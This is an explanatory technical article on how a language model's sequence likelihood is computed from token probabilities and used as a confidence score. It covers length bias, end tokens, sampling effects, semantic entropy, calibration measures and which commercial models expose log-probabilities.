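# Sequence likelihood as a confidence signal for language models: how it is computed, why it favours short outputs, and how it is normalised

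## Token probabilities and what a confidence score is for

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small unit, or token, at a time and gives a probability to every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a finished response gives the probability of the whole response, called its sequence likelihood. Researchers and developers use this number, or scores they derive from it, to judge how far to trust an answer. It takes little extra computation, since the model has to compute the token probabilities anyway in order to write. However, it is not the probability that the answer is true. Models learn to predict text mainly by imitating a large body of it, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that a high probability under such a model means that a text is typical, not that it is correct.

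### Tokens and their probabilities

A token, the unit a language model reads and writes, is a word or part of a word. A model's vocabulary is its fixed set of tokens, usually roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand of them. Most common English words are one token each, but other languages usually need more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of a paper by Einstein. A response's length is its number of tokens, so it depends on the language and how the model splits words, as well as on how much information the response contains.

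At each step, the model takes the prompt and the text it has written so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with the probabilities summing to 1. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and only four candidate words at each step. The model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If it writes "all", that word is added to the text and the model computes a new distribution, which gives 0.77 to "the", 0.17 to "your", 0.04 to "our" and 0.02 to "of". The token probability of a word in a response is the probability the model gave it at the step where it was written, given the prompt and all earlier tokens of the response.

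A response ends when the model produces a special end token. This token is part of the vocabulary, so the model assigns it a probability at every step, as it does for every other token.

Probabilities are easier to work with as logarithms, because logarithms turn products into sums. The natural logarithm of 0.44 is −0.82 and that of 0.77 is −0.26. Their sum is −1.08, whose exponential is 0.34, the same as 0.44 × 0.77. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative values.

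Entropy uses the same logarithms to measure how spread out a distribution is. The recipe is to take minus the log-probability of each token, weight it by the token's probability, and add up:

- After "So long and thanks for": 0.44 × 0.82 + 0.33 × 1.11 + 0.15 × 1.90 + 0.08 × 2.53 = 1.21.
- After "So long and thanks for all", the same sum comes to 0.71, since one candidate now has most of the probability.

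Four equally likely tokens would give an entropy of 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens, and a single token with probability 1 would give 0. Entropy is a property of the whole distribution, so it is the same whichever token the model writes next, whereas a token probability applies only to the token the model wrote.

### From probabilities to a response

The model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a separate rule, the decoding method, picks one. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. It is simple and always gives the same response to the same prompt, but because each choice is based only on the next token's probability, it can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and the most probable next token has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and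 produces a pair with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, although the best pair starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial responses at once. At each step it extends all of them by one token and keeps a fixed number with the highest sums of log-probabilities. Keeping two would be enough to find the 0.36 above. The method works well for translation, where the input largely determines the output. For chat it tends to produce bland and repetitive text, and Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems had largely dropped it by 2026.

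Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so "all" comes up in 44% of draws and "that" in 8%. Repeated runs therefore give different responses. The weakness of sampling is that the small probabilities of many unlikely tokens add up. If implausible tokens share 3% of the probability at each step, a response of 500 tokens will almost surely contain at least one. Developers therefore reshape the distribution before drawing from it. Some remove the least likely tokens, and others lower a setting called the temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely ones. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. Strictly, the token probability is still 0.44, the figure before any reshaping.

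### What people do with a confidence score

A confidence score is a number meant to be higher when a response is more likely to be right. An uncertainty score is the same with the sign reversed. Either can be computed from token probabilities. Other sources include a percentage the model states when asked, the agreement among several sampled answers, and the output of a separate classifier.

Confidence scores are most commonly used to hold back doubtful answers. A system can decline to answer when the score is low, or pass the case to a person, which matters most where errors can do serious harm, as in medicine. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, studied a system that acts on answers scoring above a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. They used one small model, with two billion parameters, and 10,705 questions, nearly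 all of them about a passage that contains the answer. The model got 81% right. With their best score, which came from a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, the system could accept 62% of the answers at 95% accuracy. Of the answers left for the reviewer, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% overall.

A score can also be used to choose among candidates. Beam search does this when selecting which partial responses to keep, and a developer who has sampled ten answers to one question can keep the highest-scoring one.

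A confidence score can also flag likely errors inside a longer text. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) had models write biographies of famous people, split each biography into single claims with the help of GPT-4, and scored each claim from the probabilities of its tokens. A reader can then check only the two or three lowest-scoring claims.

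### Ranking and calibration

These uses require different things of a score. Picking the best of ten answers, or sending the most doubtful tenth of cases to a reviewer, only requires that right answers score higher than wrong ones. But someone who uses a displayed score of 0.9 to decide whether to act needs the number itself to be correct, a property called calibration. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines calibration as the condition that, for every value p, a fraction p of all answers with confidence p are right.

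A score can have either property without the other. This example has five answers, three right and two wrong, each with three made-up confidence scores. Each row stands for a thousand answers of the same kind, so that the frequencies are meaningful.

| Answer | Outcome | Bunched score | Constant score | Spread score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | right | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | right | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
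| C | right | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| D | wrong | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| E | wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The bunched score ranks perfectly, with every right answer above every wrong one, but it is badly calibrated. It averages 0.97 when only 60% of the answers are right, and anyone who acted on every answer scored above 0.9 would act on both errors. The constant score is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every answer 0.60 and 60% are right, but it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The spread score ranks one wrong answer, D, above one right answer, C. Its average is also 0.60, but calibration requires accuracy to match confidence at each score, and none of the answers at 0.70 are right.

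The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the fraction of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, and *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) computes it directly from these pairs. A tie counts as half. Three right and two wrong answers make six pairs. The bunched score orders all six correctly, so its AUROC is 1. The spread score gets only C against D wrong, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The constant score ties on all six pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

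AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if every probability is replaced by its logarithm or all scores are squeezed into a narrow band. AUROC can therefore compare scores on different scales, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it instead of calibration measures for that reason. But a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports several open models whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but was poorly calibrated.

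The made-up scores have real counterparts in the gate experiment. Alves and Vermeersch measured calibration by the average gap between score and observed accuracy. The model's stated confidence had a gap of only 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.57, barely better than guessing. It took only eight distinct values across all the answers, and no threshold on it could bring the accepted answers to 90% accuracy. The classifier on the model's internal state had a gap of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.88. The classifier's fault is much easier to repair. Rescaling its scores without changing their order cut the gap to 0.006 and left the AUROC unchanged, whereas no such rescaling could have improved the ranking of the stated confidence.

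AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a strict gate depends only on the highest-scoring answers. In the same experiment, four scores, including the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, all had an AUROC of 0.80, but the share of answers they let through at a target of 95% accuracy ranged from 9% to 23%. AUROC also requires every answer to be labelled right or wrong. Translations and summaries are better or worse by degrees, and Vashurin and colleagues object that researchers have drawn the line between right and wrong rather arbitrarily in such cases, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

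Their preferred measure, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), works with graded quality. It tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are dropped one at a time. In the example, quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Going by the spread score, E is dropped first, then C, D and B. An ideal order drops the wrong answers first, and a random order leaves the average at 0.60 in expectation.

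| Answers kept | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal dropping | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spread score | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random dropping | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each row traces a curve, and PRR compares the areas under the curves:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random dropping) / (area for ideal dropping − area for random dropping)

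If we approximate the area by summing the five columns, ideal dropping gains 1.35 over random dropping and the spread score gains 1.02, so the spread score's PRR is about 0.75. The bunched score drops E and D first, as ideal dropping does, so its PRR is 1. The constant score provides no ranking, so its PRR is 0 on average. Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the ranking and does not measure calibration.

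A PRR below 0 means that dropping answers by the score is worse than dropping them at random. When Vashurin and colleagues grouped their results by output length, the highest PRR was 0.78, for a score based on how closely several sampled answers agree in meaning. Using the probability a model gave to "True" when asked to verify its own answer produced a PRR as low as −0.51.

The most direct confidence score for a model's answer is the probability of the whole answer. Each further token multiplies that probability by a number no greater than 1, so the score tends to fall as answers get longer. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that, in German-to-English translation, the model's confidence by this measure fell as the translations got longer, while their measured quality hardly changed.

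## How the probability of a response is computed

The chain rule of probability justifies multiplying token probabilities. It holds for any sequence of events, however strongly they depend on one another.

### The chain rule

Write x for the prompt and y for a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, where yₙ is the end token. By definition, the probability of one event given another is the probability of both divided by the probability of the given one. For the first two tokens this means:

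p(y₂ | x, y₁) = p(y₁, y₂ | x) / p(y₁ | x)

Multiplying both sides by p(y₁ | x) shows that the probability of the pair is p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁). The same step brings in the third token, then the fourth, and so on to the end:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor on the right is a token probability.

This equation is an identity, so it doesn't assume that the tokens are independent. An independence assumption would drop the earlier tokens from each factor, and the result would be badly wrong. A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.15 as the first word of an answer but 0.70 after "The capital of Australia is". The chain rule needs no conditional independence assumptions either, although *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) describes the same product as a set of them. Such an assumption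 comes in only if the model doesn't condition on all of the earlier text, for instance because the text is too long for its input. Even then, the product is the exact probability under that model.

Malinin and Gales also explain that models compute probabilities token by token because no model could store a probability for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ sequences of eight tokens, and responces can be much longer. Under the chain rule, the model instead predicts one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, so the probability of an eight-token sequence is the product of only eight factors. Quantities that depend on all possible sequences, such as the entropy of the distribution over whole responses, still cannot be computed exactly, so researchers estimate them from samples.

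### Scoring a response

When a model writes a response, the software only has to keep the token probabilities as they come. Scoring a text that already exists, such as "Canberra" when the model wrote "Sydney", takes one extra run of the model, called a forward pass:

1. Join the prompt and the response into one sequence of tokens and run the model over it. At every position the model returns a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. It can process all positions at once because the text is already there and each output depends only on the tokens up to that point.
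2. Turn the logits at each position into log-probabilities with an operation called log-softmax, which subtracts the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials from each logit.
3. At each position, pick out the value for the token that actually comes next. The value for the first response token therefore comes from the last position of the prompt.
4. Skip the values for the prompt's own tokens and add up the rest.

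Suppose four candidates have logits 4.00, 3.49, 2.80 and 1.70. Their exponentials sum to 109.3, whose logarithm is 4.69. The second candidate's log-probability is then 3.49 − 4.69 = −1.20, or a probability of 0.30. Adding 10 to all four logits would leave this probability unchanged, so a logit has no meaning by itself and a sum of raw logits is not a log-probability. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) describes the sequence log-probability as the sum of the logits, but it uses "logits" for the values after log-softmax.

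The sum excludes the prompt's tokens because the aim is to compute the probability of the response given the prompt. Including them would give the probability of the prompt and response together. This would add the same amount to the score of every response to the same prompt, but when scores are compared across prompts, an oddly worded question would lower the score of any answer to it.

Adding the logarithms of token probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, but it avoids producing numbers too small for a computer to store. If each token in a 500-token response has a probability of 0.8, the product is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer would store the product as 0. This is called underflow, and it would give all sufficiently long responses the same score of zero. In the 64-bit format, the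 same problem would occur at about 3,300 tokens. The sum of the natural logarithms for the 500-token response is −111.6, which either format can store.

### The capital of Australia

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" (the probabilities here are invented). At the first step the model gives 0.50 to "The", 0.30 to "Sydney", 0.15 to "Canberra" and 0.05 to all other tokens combined. After either city name it gives 0.90 to the end token. The one-word answer "Sydney" therefore has a probability of 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.270, and "Canberra" has 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135.

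The model might instead answer in a full sentence, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." With the full stop and the end token this has eight factors:

| Token | The | capital | of | Australia | is | Canberra | . | end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Log-probability | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.36 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
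| Product so far | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The log-probabilities sum to −1.47, and the exponential of that is 0.230. If the sentence names Sydney instead, the factor of 0.70 becomes 0.25 and the others stay the same, so the product is 0.082.

| Response | Tokens | Sequence log-probability | Sequence probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sydney" | 2 | −1.31 | 0.270 |
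| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 8 | −1.47 | 0.230 |
| "Canberra" | 2 | −2.00 | 0.135 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | 8 | −2.50 | 0.082 |

The most probable of the four responses is wrong, even though the model gives Canberra the higher probability, 0.70 to 0.25, once it has started a sentence. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) computes the same kind of sum for the outputs of several models that work together on insurance pricing, but doesn't treat it as the chance that a model has done its task.

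### Where the response ends

Without the end token, the product for "Sydney" is 0.30. This is the probability that the response begins with "Sydney", so it includes responses such as "Sydney, of course" and "Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra". Multiplying by the probability of the end token gives the probability that "Sydney" is the whole response.

Complete responses are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added, and the total never exceeds 1. The four above add up to 0.717. The probabilities of beginnings can overlap. "The" has a probability of 0.50, which already includes the 0.45 for "The capital", because every response that begins with "The capital" also begins with "The".

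In the example, the four responses rank in the same order with or without the end token, but including it can change the order. Suppose the model often adds an explanation after "Sydney" and so gives the end token a probability of only 0.40 there. The complete response "Sydney" then has a probability of 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, below the 0.135 of "Canberra". Without the end token, "Sydney" would still rank above "Canberra", with 0.30 against 0.15.

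A response cut off by a length limit has no end token, so the product of its token probabilities is the probability that a response begins with that text. With a limit of three tokens, the sentence would stop at "The capital of", and its score would be 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.43. This is higher than the score of any complete response in the example, even though the text contains no answer. It makes sense to separate cut-off responses from complete ones, or at least to mark them.

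Some experiments end responses at a particular character instead. Lin and colleagues found that an earlier procedure for generating short answers often cut them off after the full stop in an abbreviation such as "Dr.". They changed the prompt so that each answer ended with a line break, and kept any text after a full stop. The line break here serves as the end token, and researchers must again decide whether to count it.

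### Temperature and top-p

Sampling methods often reshape the model's distribution before drawing a token, so a response's probability can be computed from either the original or the reshaped distribution. Temperature sampling divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines log-probabilities at a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a set value p, drops the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k sampling does the same with a fixed number of tokens.

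Top-p and top-k rescale the token probabilities at every step, by a different factor each time. Lin and colleagues accept that the two methods change the distribution of responses, but they overlook the varying factor when they argue that the unmodified product still ranks responses correctly because the new probabilities are proportional to the old ones. Setting p to 0.8 in the example shows how the factor varies. At the first step, "The" and "Sydney" together reach 0.80, so "Canberra" drops out and the other two rise to 0.625 and 0.375. After that, any token with a probability of 0.80 or more becomes certain. The only remaining choice is between the two cities inside the sentence, where 0.70 and 0.25 become 0.74 and 0.26.

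| Response | Unmodified | Top-p of 0.8 | Temperature of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sydney" | 0.270 | 0.375 | 0.244 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 0.230 | 0.461 | 0.575 |
| "Canberra" | 0.135 | 0 | 0.061 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | 0.082 | 0.164 | 0.073 |

The temperature column assumes that all the remaining probability at each step belongs to one other token. Both methods make the sentence about Canberra more probable than "Sydney", and the sentence about Sydney more probable than "Canberra".

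The reshaped probabilities are the right ones for showing how often the whole system produces each response. The unmodified ones describe the model itself and are usually the better basis for a confidence score. Greedy decoding, for example, always picks the same response to a prompt, so the reshaped probability of that response is 1 however low its unmodified probability is. Software can report either set, so it helps to check which one a program returns.

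### One text, several token sequences

The probability computed so far is for one sequence of tokens, but the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. A vocabulary that contains "Canberra" as one token probably also contains shorter pieces, such as "Can" and "berra". The word has eight letters and thus seven places to cut it, which allows 128 splits if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. The probability that the model writes the word is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible splits. The usual figure counts only one split, so it is a lower bound on that sum.

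Other ways of splitting the same text into tokens normally add little probability, because in training a model mostly sees each word split in one standard way. But if a developer stores a response as text and splits it into tokens again to rescore it, the new split may differ from the one the model generated, and the score can drop sharply. Storing the tokens themselves avoids this.

Small variations in spelling create a similar problem, because "yes" and "Yes" are different tokens with the same meaning. *System1-Arena* (2026) reads a model's answers directly from single-token probabilities, and adds those of the capitalised and lower-case forms.

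Models also differ in how they split text into tokens. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing the outputs of two models side by side, warns that the 26th token of one model's response may not cover the same text as the 26th token of the other's. These differences affect the probability of the whole text less than the probabilities of individual tokens. One model might write "Canberra" as a single token with probability 0.15, and another might write "Can" with 0.16 and "berra" with 0.94. Both give the word a probability of about 0.15, but any average over tokens would differ because the token counts differ.

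### Differences between runs

The same model can return slightly different log-probabilities for the same request. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the one-letter prompt "x" for two weeks in August 2025, and the log-probability of a given next token fluctuated around its average. One cause is that providers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the other requests in the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Computers round after each operation, so a different order can change the last digits of the result. Another cause is that successive requests may run on different hardware.

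These differences are small for one token, but they can add up. If the log-probability of each of the eight tokens is too high by 0.01, the sentence's probability rises from 0.230 to 0.249. Over 500 tokens, the same error would raise the log-probability by 5 and multiply the probability by about 148. These are worst cases, because independent errors would partly cancel. A small difference can also change which of two nearly equal tokens is more probable, and then even greedy decoding produces a different response from that point on.

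A provider can also change the model itself without telling users. Chauvin and colleagues showed that averaging the log-probabilities from ten one-token requests is often sufficient to detect a change as small as a single step of further training. They checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. The method flagged 9 likely changes at the provider Fireworks over a combined 4.1 years of tracking, and 11 at Chutes over a combined 13 years. A developer who sets a confidence threshold on such a service can't assume that the threshold will indicate the same level of confidence next year.

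### Answers that follow reasoning

Many current models write a reasoning text before they answer, and some providers hide it from the user. This makes "the probability of the answer" ambiguous. Write r for the reasoning and a for the answer. The probability that the model ends up giving a particular answer is a sum over every reasoning text it could have written:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

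The usual figure is only p(a | x, r), for the single reasoning text the model wrote, and it can be very different from the answer's probability across all possible reasoning texts. Suppose that in 60% of runs a model recalls that Australia built a city to be its capital, and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01. In the other 40% it starts from the largest city, and gives "Sydney" 0.95 and "Canberra" 0.05. Overall, the probability of "Canberra" is 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.614, and that of "Sydney" is 0.386. But a user who gets a run of the second kind will usually see "Sydney", reported with a probability of 0.95. The reasoning has mostly determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the figure leaves out the uncertainty about which reasoning the model would follow.

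No one can compute the sum exactly, because there are too many possible reasoning texts. A developer can estimate it by having the model reason, say, ten times, scoring the same answer after each text and taking the mean. Counting how often the answer comes up also works but is noisier. Either method takes about ten times as much computation as reasoning once.

Multiplying in the token probabilities of the reasoning doesn't help, because the result is the probability of this exact reasoning followed by this answer. For 500 typical tokens of reasoning, that would be a number like 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹, and the answer would have little effect on it.

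Published results can mix the two quantities. *System1-Arena* asks open models multiple-choice questions, such as which date falls 80 days after a given one, and reads the probabilities of the labels A to D at the position where the answer starts. For models that answer without reasoning, this is p(a | x). GPT-OSS reasons first, and *System1-Arena* reads its label probabilities after the reasoning, so they depend on the particular reasoning the model generated.

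### Which models return token log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read the whole distribution at every step, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out. Commercial services that offer log-probabilities usually return one for each token of the response, plus those of a few of the most likely alternatives. These are enough to compute the probability of the response the model wrote, but not the exact entropy, which requires the whole distribution, or the probability of a different response. For example, if the model wrote "Sydney", the list for the first step would include "Canberra" at 0.15, but the service wouldn't return the probability of the end token after "Canberra".

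The leading commercial models now give less access to log-probabilities than they used to. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 alternatives per position, o1 and GPT-5 returned no log-probabilities at all, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned at most 5 alternatives, and only in some configurations. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless they have switched reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow reasoning to be switched off, so they return no log-probabilities.

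Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, but by November Gemini 3.0 Pro no longer had them. A developer who asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, was told in August 2026 that it was intended and applied to all 3.X models. Anthropic's Claude has never returned log-probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a program written for OpenAI's service can send its requests to Claude, but Anthropic's service ignores the log-probability settings. It ignores most unsupported settings without an error message, so a developer may not notice until the numbers are missing.

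| Models | Token log-probabilities |
| --- | --- |
| Open-weight models on one's own hardware | Yes, for the whole vocabulary |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, with up to 20 alternatives |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | In some configurations, with up to 5 alternatives |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, with up to 20 alternatives |
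| Gemini 3.X | No |
| Claude | No |

Smaller services and other developers vary in what they return. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists DeepSeek's service as returning up to 20 alternatives, but warns that some of its reasoning models may restrict the option. Chauvin and colleagues tested OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, and found that in 2025 only 23% of the model services they could reach returned log-probabilities. These included all the models then available from xAI. They also note that researchers have used log-probabilities to recover hidden prompts and to work out parts of a proprietary model's internal structure, which may be one reason some companies withhold them.

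Without log-probabilities, the remaining option is to estimate a response's probability by asking the same question many times and counting how often that response appears. This works for short answers, but a precise estimate takes many samples. Even after 100, the estimate for a response with a true probability of 0.082 would typically be off by about 0.03. The method doesn't work for a paragraph with a probability of one in a billion, because the same paragraph would almost never come up twice.

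## What the probability of one response says about confidence

In the running example, the response "Sydney" has a sequence probability of 0.270, so about 270 of a thousand responses sampled from the model's unmodified distribution would be exactly "Sydney". This probability can differ from the chance that the answer is right, both because the model may have learned errors and because the probability covers only one of the many ways the model could word the answer.

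### One wording among many

The two strings that name Canberra have a total probability of 0.230 + 0.135 = 0.365, and the two that name Sydney have 0.270 + 0.082 = 0.352. Among these four responses, the correct answer, Canberra, is therefore slightly more probable than Sydney, even though the most probable single response names Sydney. Other responses share the remaining 0.283, and including them could widen or reverse this difference.

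Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the probability of a meaning c as the sum over all the strings that express it:

p(c | x) = Σ p(y | x), over every response y with meaning c

The probability of one string is only a lower bound on the probability of its meaning, because other strings can express the same meaning. The gap depends on how many common wordings the answer has. It is small for a year, which people nearly always write the same way, but a single wording of an explanation has only a tiny fraction of the meaning's probability.

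Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that when different wordings of an answer compete for probability, this can spoil multiple-choice tests that pick the option with the highest string probability. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which is right but isn't an option, leaving little for the correct option, the rare phrase "whirlpool bath". They divide each option's probability by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:", so that rare phrases aren't penalised for being rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33% to 58%, but lowered it on the easier set of ARC, another science test, from 74% to 63%.

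Competition between wordings cannot change the model's choice if all the strings outside the options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options, according to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023). With "Sydney" and "Canberra" as the only options, the gap is 0.135 and the other strings total 0.595, so competition could change the choice. In this case, adding in the probabilities of the two full sentences reverses the order of the options.

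Kuhn and colleagues estimate the probabilities of meanings by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping them by meaning, and adding up the probabilities in each group. Two answers go in the same group if a smaller language model classifies each as implying the other. The entropy of the group totals is called semantic entropy. Suppose the samples include all four responses in the example, and we rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. The entropy over the four strings is 1.29, but over the two meanings it is 0.69, the value for an even split between two cities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also describes a discrete variant that uses only the share of samples in each group, so it works with services that don't return token probabilities.

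In their tests on sentence-length answers, with six models and five question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy over strings. However, semantic entropy is a property of the question, so in the example it is 0.69 whether the user sees "Canberra" or "Sydney". Farquhar and colleagues point out that it also misses errors the model makes consistently. In an example from *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria answers "Canberra" in all five samples, although the capital is Melbourne.

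*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could in principle detect such cases, because a model may give a low probability to an answer it repeats. This seems unlikely to help much, because when nearly all samples have the same meaning, a low string probability mostly reflects a choice among wordings. In the Victoria example, the string "Canberra" has a probability of 0.90, so sequence probability does not flag the error either.

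### From scoring rules to the most probable response

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation, since the model has to generate perhaps ten responses to assess one. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that one response is enough if it is the most probable one. Their argument, which starts from scoring rules, is the best theoretical case for the raw sequence probability.

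A scoring rule grades a probabilistic forecast, such as a 70% chance of rain, once the outcome is known. Here the score is a penalty, so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score.

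Each rule also gives a measure of uncertainty, which is the average penalty when outcomes are distributed as forecast. For a language model, the forecast is its distribution over whole responses, and the outcome is a response sampled from it.

Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is minus the log-probability of the outcome, so the average penalty is

Σ p(y | x) × (−log p(y | x)), over every possible response y

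The entropy of the distribution over responses is usually called predictive entropy. Researchers estimate it by sampling responses and averaging their negative log-probabilities. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over the meanings of responses.

Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if the outcome is the mode, the most probable response, and 1 if it is anything else. Writing y* for the mode, the average penalty is

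1 − p(y* | x)

In the example this is 1 − 0.270 = 0.730. The measure depends on a single response, so it doesn't require averaging over the others. Earlier work used p(y* | x), called maximum sequence probability, as a simple baseline without a theoretical justification.

The paper's formula for the zero-one penalty contains a slip. It sets the penalty to 1 − p(y | x) if y is the mode, y*, and 0 otherwise. The average penalty would then be p(y* | x) × (1 − p(y* | x)), which is 0.09 whether the mode has probability 0.1 or 0.9. The standard rule, as given in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), gives 1 − p(y* | x), so the result is still correct.

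The full derivation has a second term for epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from a lack of knowledge. It measures how much the answer would change under other models that fit the training data equally well. Estimating it would mean considering every possible setting of billions of parameters, so Aichberger and colleagues leave it out, as most work on entropy does. The remaining term measures the spread of one model's own responses.

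Another weakness of the zero-one rule, which the logarithmic rule does not share, is that it is proper but not strictly proper (*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, 2025). A forecast that gives "Sydney" 0.99 gets the same penalty as one that gives it 0.27, provided "Sydney" has the highest probability in both. The rule therefore never rewards a model for getting the value of the top probability right, although the uncertainty measure uses that value.

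### Min-entropy and the greedy shortcut

In practice, Aichberger and colleagues use −log p(y* | x) instead of 1 − p(y* | x). This ranks prompts in the same order and avoids underflow. Information theorists call it the min-entropy. It is never larger than the ordinary entropy, because it is the smallest of the −log p values that the ordinary entropy averages over all responses.

The entropy of a model's distribution over responses can be much higher than its min-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability of the most likely response. Suppose one response has a probability of 0.5. If a single other response has the rest, both measures are 0.69 nats. If a thousand equally likely responses share the rest instead, the entropy rises to 4.15 nats but the min-entropy is still 0.69.

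Finding the mode exactly would require a search through all possible responses, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it by greedy decoding. Their score, G-NLL (greedy negative log-likelihood), is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens that greedy decoding picks:

G-NLL = −Σ log (highest token probability at step t), over all steps t

In the running example, greedy decoding starts with "The", which has a probability of 0.50, and produces the sentence about Canberra. That sentence has a G-NLL of 1.47, while the mode, "Sydney", gives a min-entropy of 1.31. Greedy decoding can miss the mode, but its output can't be more probable than the mode, so G-NLL is never below the min-entropy.

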